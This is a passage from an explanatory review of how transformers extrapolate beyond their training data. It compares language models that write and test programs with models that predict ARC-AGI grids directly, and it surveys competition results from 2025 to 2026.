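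RASP-L has no loops, because an ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the idea to programs that repeat a RASP-L step a number of times that depends on the input. Such programs exist for copying sequences with repeated symbols, addition and parity (even or odd). Transformers that were trained to apply the same layers for the required number of passes, and shown only the correct final answer, extrapolated better than the alternatives tested.

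*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the conjecture that makes the condition about short programs more precise. In this version, a transformer extrapolates exactly when C-RASP, the language in Yang and colleagues' theorem, can express a solution. One apparent counterexample is the even-or-odd task with at most 50 a's. C-RASP can express it, but transformers still fail on longer strings.

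Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to program length. C-RASP has no operation for "even", so the program must list the 26 even counts from 0 to 50. Testing for more than 50 a's takes one comparison with a six-bit number. They prove that, for two restricted forms of C-RASP, the number of training strings needed grows at most exponentially with program length. If that number doubled with each unit of length, a six-unit program would need 64 strings and a 26-unit program would need 67 million. In their experiments, transformers extrapolated almost perfectly on the "more than" task and failed on the even-or-odd task at moderate limits.

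The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the even-or-odd task might need far fewer strings. Like Yang and colleagues' theorem, it also assumes an ideal learner. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that the existence of a short program makes a task easy for a real transformer. A large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together and may not find the useful one.

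### Learned rules or wider training?

In all these successes, the designer supplied something that a program would otherwise provide. Convolutions and looped layers reuse the same weights, and Breslow's formula for the number of passes gives the network a measure of the problem's size. MLC and randomised positions add many more combinations or positions to the training data.

One interpretation is that training then produces something like a program in the weights. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, networks that had practised many tasks could infer rules from a few examples and apply them to new combinations of colours and animals. The paper describes what they learned as an algorithm. The RASP-L results also fit this interpretation, because they link a network's success to the existence of a short program that works at every length.

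The other interpretation is that the training data now cover the test, or come close enough for the network to substitute new symbols into familiar patterns. This fits the evidence on MLC better. MLC fails at four repetitions after training on three and five, which should not happen if it had learned "repeat $n$ times". It can also solve both parts of a query and still fail on the whole, which should not happen if it could apply "reverse" and "keep" in any order.

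Looped and convolutional networks that score 100% on problems harder than any in training are stronger evidence that networks can learn procedures. But the designer chose the loop, and the network only had to learn what to do on each pass.

Better tests could distinguish the two interpretations. Researchers could leave a value or combination out of the middle of the training range, as Goodale and Mascarenhas did, and check whether the network fills the gap. They could also add the failed combination to the training data. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* proposes training on a wider range of languages to see whether the failures disappear or move to other cases. If training on "reverse, keep, reverse" fixed the errors on that sequence but left other untrained sequences just as hard, coverage would be the better explanation.

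But behaviour alone can't settle the question. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a language with four sentences, for which a list of all four would behave exactly like a rule that generates them. The paper on recombination therefore sets a higher standard, which is to extract an explicit grammar from the network's internal activity and show that the grammar accounts for the network's answers. So far, researchers have traced the internal steps networks use for individual tasks, such as applying a single function, but have not recovered a whole grammar.

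## What changes when language models write and test the programs?

When GPT-4 wrote programs for block structures, it never ran them, so it could not find out that a staircase program was wrong. Newer systems run the language model's program, show the model the results and let it try again, although a program that fits all the examples can still be wrong. Using a language model to write Python also eases two problems that limit other program-based learners. Python can express many more concepts than a small DSL, and a model trained on large amounts of code can start from plausible programs instead of searching blindly.

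### Propose, run, revise

The loop has four steps:

1. The language model reads the examples and proposes a program.
2. The computer runs the program on each example input.
3. It compares the results with the correct outputs and sends any mismatches or error messages back to the model.
4. The model revises the program. The cycle repeats until a program reproduces every example or the budget runs out.

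Suppose a puzzle has grids with a single row, where 0 is an empty cell and other digits are colours:

```
3 0 0 0  →  0 3 0 0
0 0 5 5  →  5 0 0 5
```

The model's first program moves each coloured cell one place to the right and drops any cell that leaves the grid. This works for the first example but turns the second into 0 0 0 5. To fix this, the model might make the lost cell reappear at the left end, or it might add the rule "if a cell leaves the grid, put a 5 in the first position". Both repairs fit both examples, but for the test input 0 0 0 7, the first gives 7 0 0 0 and the second gives 5 0 0 0. The loop would accept either one because it only checks the examples.

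Poetiq, an AI company, built a well-known system of this kind for ARC-AGI. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the system has a language model write code for each puzzle, then runs and checks the code and fixes errors. It combines several independent runs to make the result more reliable.

Other systems keep a population of candidates and repeatedly prompt the model to improve them. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on evolutionary methods for these puzzles, traces their progress. Berman's first system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python programs and scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. Pang's system added a growing library of reusable programs, an idea from DreamCoder, and scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

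Berman's second system used a newer model, Grok-4, and evolved rules in ordinary English instead of Python. It scored 79.6% and 29.4%, slightly higher than Pang's system. A computer can't run an English sentence, so the language model itself has to apply the rule to the grid. Repeated revision can evidently work without runnable code, but these two systems differ in too many ways to show which form of rule is better.

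The loop also depends heavily on the language model it uses. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work on Python-writing systems for ARC-AGI-2. The work included an attempt to extend SOAR, a self-improving program search that had solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. The final score was 1.67%, or two tasks out of 120.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

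A language model can also predict the output grid directly, without writing a program. Li, Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on ARC-AGI-1 and found that each solved different tasks. According to *Tycho* (2026), programs did better when a puzzle needed exact computation or combined operations, while direct prediction did better on perceptual concepts that are hard to specify precisely. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) adds that combining the two brought performance close to human level on ARC-AGI-1.

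*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using a recent general-purpose model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. For direct prediction, the model answered each test input 12 times, and its two most frequent answers became its two permitted attempts. For program-based prediction, the model wrote up to 16 programs in a DSL of 91 functions. The computer ranked the programs by how many examples they reproduced, then submitted the outputs of the best program and the next-best one that gave a different answer.

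A third method added an evolutionary search. It started from one or two of the language model's programs, altered and recombined their code, and kept variants that reproduced more examples. It could also call the model again to improve the programs.

Direct prediction solved 93 tasks, and the best program-writing method solved 68. Pooling the tasks solved by either program-writing method gives this breakdown:

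| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction and programs | 65 |
| Direct prediction only | 28 |
| Programs only | 7 |
| Neither | 20 |

The two approaches again solved partly different tasks, but this time direct prediction solved many more. Part of the difference came from the DSL. When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues let the model write ordinary Python as well, programs solved 81 tasks in total, and direct prediction solved 21 that the programs did not. Python did better than the DSL in all 15 comparisons without evolutionary search, even though Python programs crashed more often.

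The main difficulty was generalizing from the examples to the test. The model or the search found a program that fitted the examples for 106 of the 120 tasks, including 27 of the 28 that only direct prediction solved. But on at least 38 of those 106 tasks, the submitted programs did not give the right answer for the test.

Choosing badly among the programs explains only a small part of the gap with direct prediction. With 16 programs per task, the model wrote at least one that fitted the examples on 102 to 106 tasks. On 71 or 72 of these, at least one fitting program was also right on the test, and the ranking picked a correct one on 61 to 64. Perfect selection would have gained about ten tasks and still left programs about 20 behind. On the other tasks where a program fitted the examples, every such program was wrong on the test, like the rule that always inserts a 5.

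The same model may predict the right grid when its programs fail because direct prediction can take the test input into account. If a 7 leaves the row, for example, the model may rule out a 5 as implausible. A program has to get such cases right in advance. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit the finding that 54% of the tasks solved only by direct prediction had more than one test input, compared with 26% of those solved both ways. A task counted as solved only if every test output was correct, so a single program had to work for all the test inputs, while direct prediction handled each one separately.

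The tasks that only direct prediction solved also had larger grids, with a median of 456 cells compared with 316. This compares different puzzles, so it doesn't contradict the advantage of programs on larger block structures. Testing a size shift would require larger versions of the same puzzle.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about neural and program-based learners in general. Gemini 3.5 Flash reasons in text before it answers, so "direct" prediction can include working out a rule in words and applying it step by step. The model also wrote its 16 programs independently, without seeing how the earlier ones had failed. The evolutionary search could use the model to repair programs, but only occasionally. An agent that studies each failure before its next attempt might do better.

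Direct prediction also used more model calls, about 17 per task. But with one prediction per test input, or 1.4 calls per task, it scored 63.8 on a slightly more lenient scale that gives credit for each correct test output. The evolutionary search needed 5.2 calls per task to match that score, and independent programs needed 9.9.

### What checking is good for

Failing an example is strong evidence that a program is wrong, although passing them all doesn't prove it right. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found at most two cases in each set of 120 tasks where a program failed an example but still gave the correct test output. A system can therefore discard failing programs and rarely lose a correct answer, whereas the examples can't rule out a grid that a model predicts directly.

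A system can also use these checks to decide when to stop. When the model stopped after finding two programs that fitted the examples but gave different test outputs, it used 38% fewer calls than it was allowed and solved as many tasks as it did with all of them. When it stopped at the first fitting program, it used 73% fewer calls but solved about ten fewer tasks. A second program gives the system another chance to find the intended rule.

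A computer can also improve programs without calling the model again. Starting with the same two programs, the evolutionary search solved about nine more tasks than the programs solved unchanged. It typically added seven seconds of computing per task.

However, the search depended on the language model for its starting point. Without the model, it did not find a program that fitted all the examples for any of the 120 tasks. Case and Danger's AlexNot uses no neural network either, yet its hand-written pattern-matchers helped it solve 13.33% of the same tasks. A search evidently needs a source of good proposals, which need not be a neural network.

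### ARC-AGI-2 from 24% to 91%

The ARC Prize Foundation runs an annual competition on these puzzles through Kaggle, a website for data science contests. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 tasks each. The public evaluation set is online, while Kaggle uses a semi-private set for the live leaderboard and a private set for the final ranking. A few outside parties may have had access to the semi-private tasks, for example through companies' model interfaces, but not to the private ones.

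Computing limits also matter. Kaggle entries run offline and, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Systems outside the competition can call the largest commercial models and spend far more.

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private set. Its system was a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted grids directly. The team trained it on synthetic puzzles and then fine-tuned it on each test task's examples. Programs still helped prepare such systems, because they can generate training puzzles in large numbers. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that such large-scale generation turns ARC-AGI-2 back into the kind of problem on which data-driven methods do well.

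Shortly after the competition closed, Poetiq's code-writing system scored 54% on the semi-private set at $30.57 per task. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the previous record holder, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45% at $77.16 per task. Poetiq's system still cost about 150 times as much per task as NVARC's, which cost 20 cents.

In 2026, competitors exceeded these scores within Kaggle's limits. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the grand prize target of 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs was second. All the winning systems are open source. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but does not say which winners wrote programs, which trained weights during the test and which did both.

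*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring entry, whose design is better documented. Several independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, so coding agents can reach this level under competition conditions. That leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, so the score does not establish that the system also passed 85% on the private set.

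The agents run on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on four modest graphics cards, Frieder removed some of its specialised subnetworks, stored most of the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. Another network sped up the model's writing by predicting its next words. A run lasted up to 12 hours, or about three minutes per task if it covered both hidden sets.

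One of Frieder's selected entries also used weights trained with reinforcement learning. This training happened before the test, since the system loaded the weights at the start, whereas NVARC fine-tuned on each puzzle. The system is also a hybrid, because the refiner can change an output grid after the programs have run.

AlexNot, by contrast, searches for programs without any training. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC's 2025 system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Separately, AlexNot scored 13.33% and NVARC scored 24.03%. If all three scores applied to the same tasks, the 7.5-point gain over NVARC would mean that more than half of AlexNot's solutions were to puzzles NVARC had missed. This estimate is rough because the scores come from different test sets, but it agrees with the finding that programs and direct prediction solve partly different tasks.

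| System | How it finds an answer | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Program search without a neural network | Public evaluation | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Fine-tuned network predicts grids | Private | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both of these | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Poetiq | Language model writes and repairs code | Semi-private | 54% |
| Frieder's agents | Agents write and test programs, then a refiner revises outputs | Public leaderboard | 87.22% |
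| Fields Model | Method not described in the reported results | Private | 91.25% |

### The drop from the first version to the second

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and the designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Every kind of learner did badly when the benchmark appeared. *ARC-AGI-2* reports May 2025 results in which OpenAI's o3 model fell from 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to 3.0% on the new version. ARChitects, a 2024 competition system that fine-tuned a language model, fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. Icecuber, a hand-written program search from 2020, fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. These are relative drops of 94%, 96% and 91%, though scores below 5% may be mostly noise.

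*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, found a smaller decline across neural, symbolic and hybrid systems. It reports that scores fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 whatever the approach, which would be a relative drop of 60% to 67%. However, the drops for the seven systems it compares ranged from 23% to 77%.

The December results have made this account out of date. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 cannot exceed 100%, so a system that scores 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 has a relative drop of at most 8.75% from its ARC-AGI-1 score. The survey also concluded that combinations of more than two or three steps overwhelmed the methods of the time, because the number of possible programs grew exponentially, but that limit was evidently not permanent.

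The earlier drops also did not measure extrapolation alone. People averaged 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a relative drop of 21%, so the second version is harder. The comparison does not define the range of puzzles used in training, either. A learner may have practised on puzzles like those in either version, so a lower score on the second does not establish that its puzzles were further from the training data.

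ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with games whose rules and goals the player must discover, and the results depend strongly on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself but 85.1% inside the agent software in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which gives it a memory and lets it test its predictions with code. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against past moves and use it to plan. With this method, the same model scored 95.35% after a second, more intensive attempt at games on which it had done poorly. But memory can raise scores without such programs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing the record when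 it grew long was enough to do so. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves.

### What competition scores leave open

Competitions rank whole systems, so a difference in scores can't be traced to one component. The gap between NVARC's 24.03% and Chen's 91.25% could come from a better base model, more synthetic puzzles, running programs, training during the test, or any mixture of these. Frieder rejects a single explanation and attributes the agents' high scores to many complementary choices. Poetiq's nine-point lead over Deep Think doesn't isolate the effect of running code either, because the two systems also differed in other ways.

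Comparisons that change one component at a time are more informative. Ouellette ran GridCoder2's transformer without the search and showed that most of the system's success came from the search. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues kept the language model fixed and found that asking for programs lowered its score. Neither comparison measured what running programs contributed to the 2026 winners, which used different models and procedures.

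Competition scores also don't measure how far the puzzles were from a system's training data. The private set guards against memorised answers, since nobody could have trained on those exact tasks. But the Foundation publishes 1,000 training tasks to teach the puzzles' basic concepts, and competitors can generate many more. A hidden puzzle may combine the same rules as a synthetic one but use different colours and shapes. Some of Ouellette's flipped and rotated training tasks matched test tasks in this way.

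Pretraining adds another uncertainty, because a model's training text and code can't be identified from its open weights. However, Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, well above the 8% that a tiny recursive model had reached a year earlier. Pretraining on text is therefore not essential for a substantial score, though the training data for such a network can still include very similar puzzles.

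A more direct test of extrapolation in language models would use new puzzles in several sizes. The model would see small examples and either write a program or predict the grids, with the same number of calls for each method. Researchers could then increase the grid size while keeping the rule fixed, and compare how quickly the two methods' scores fell.
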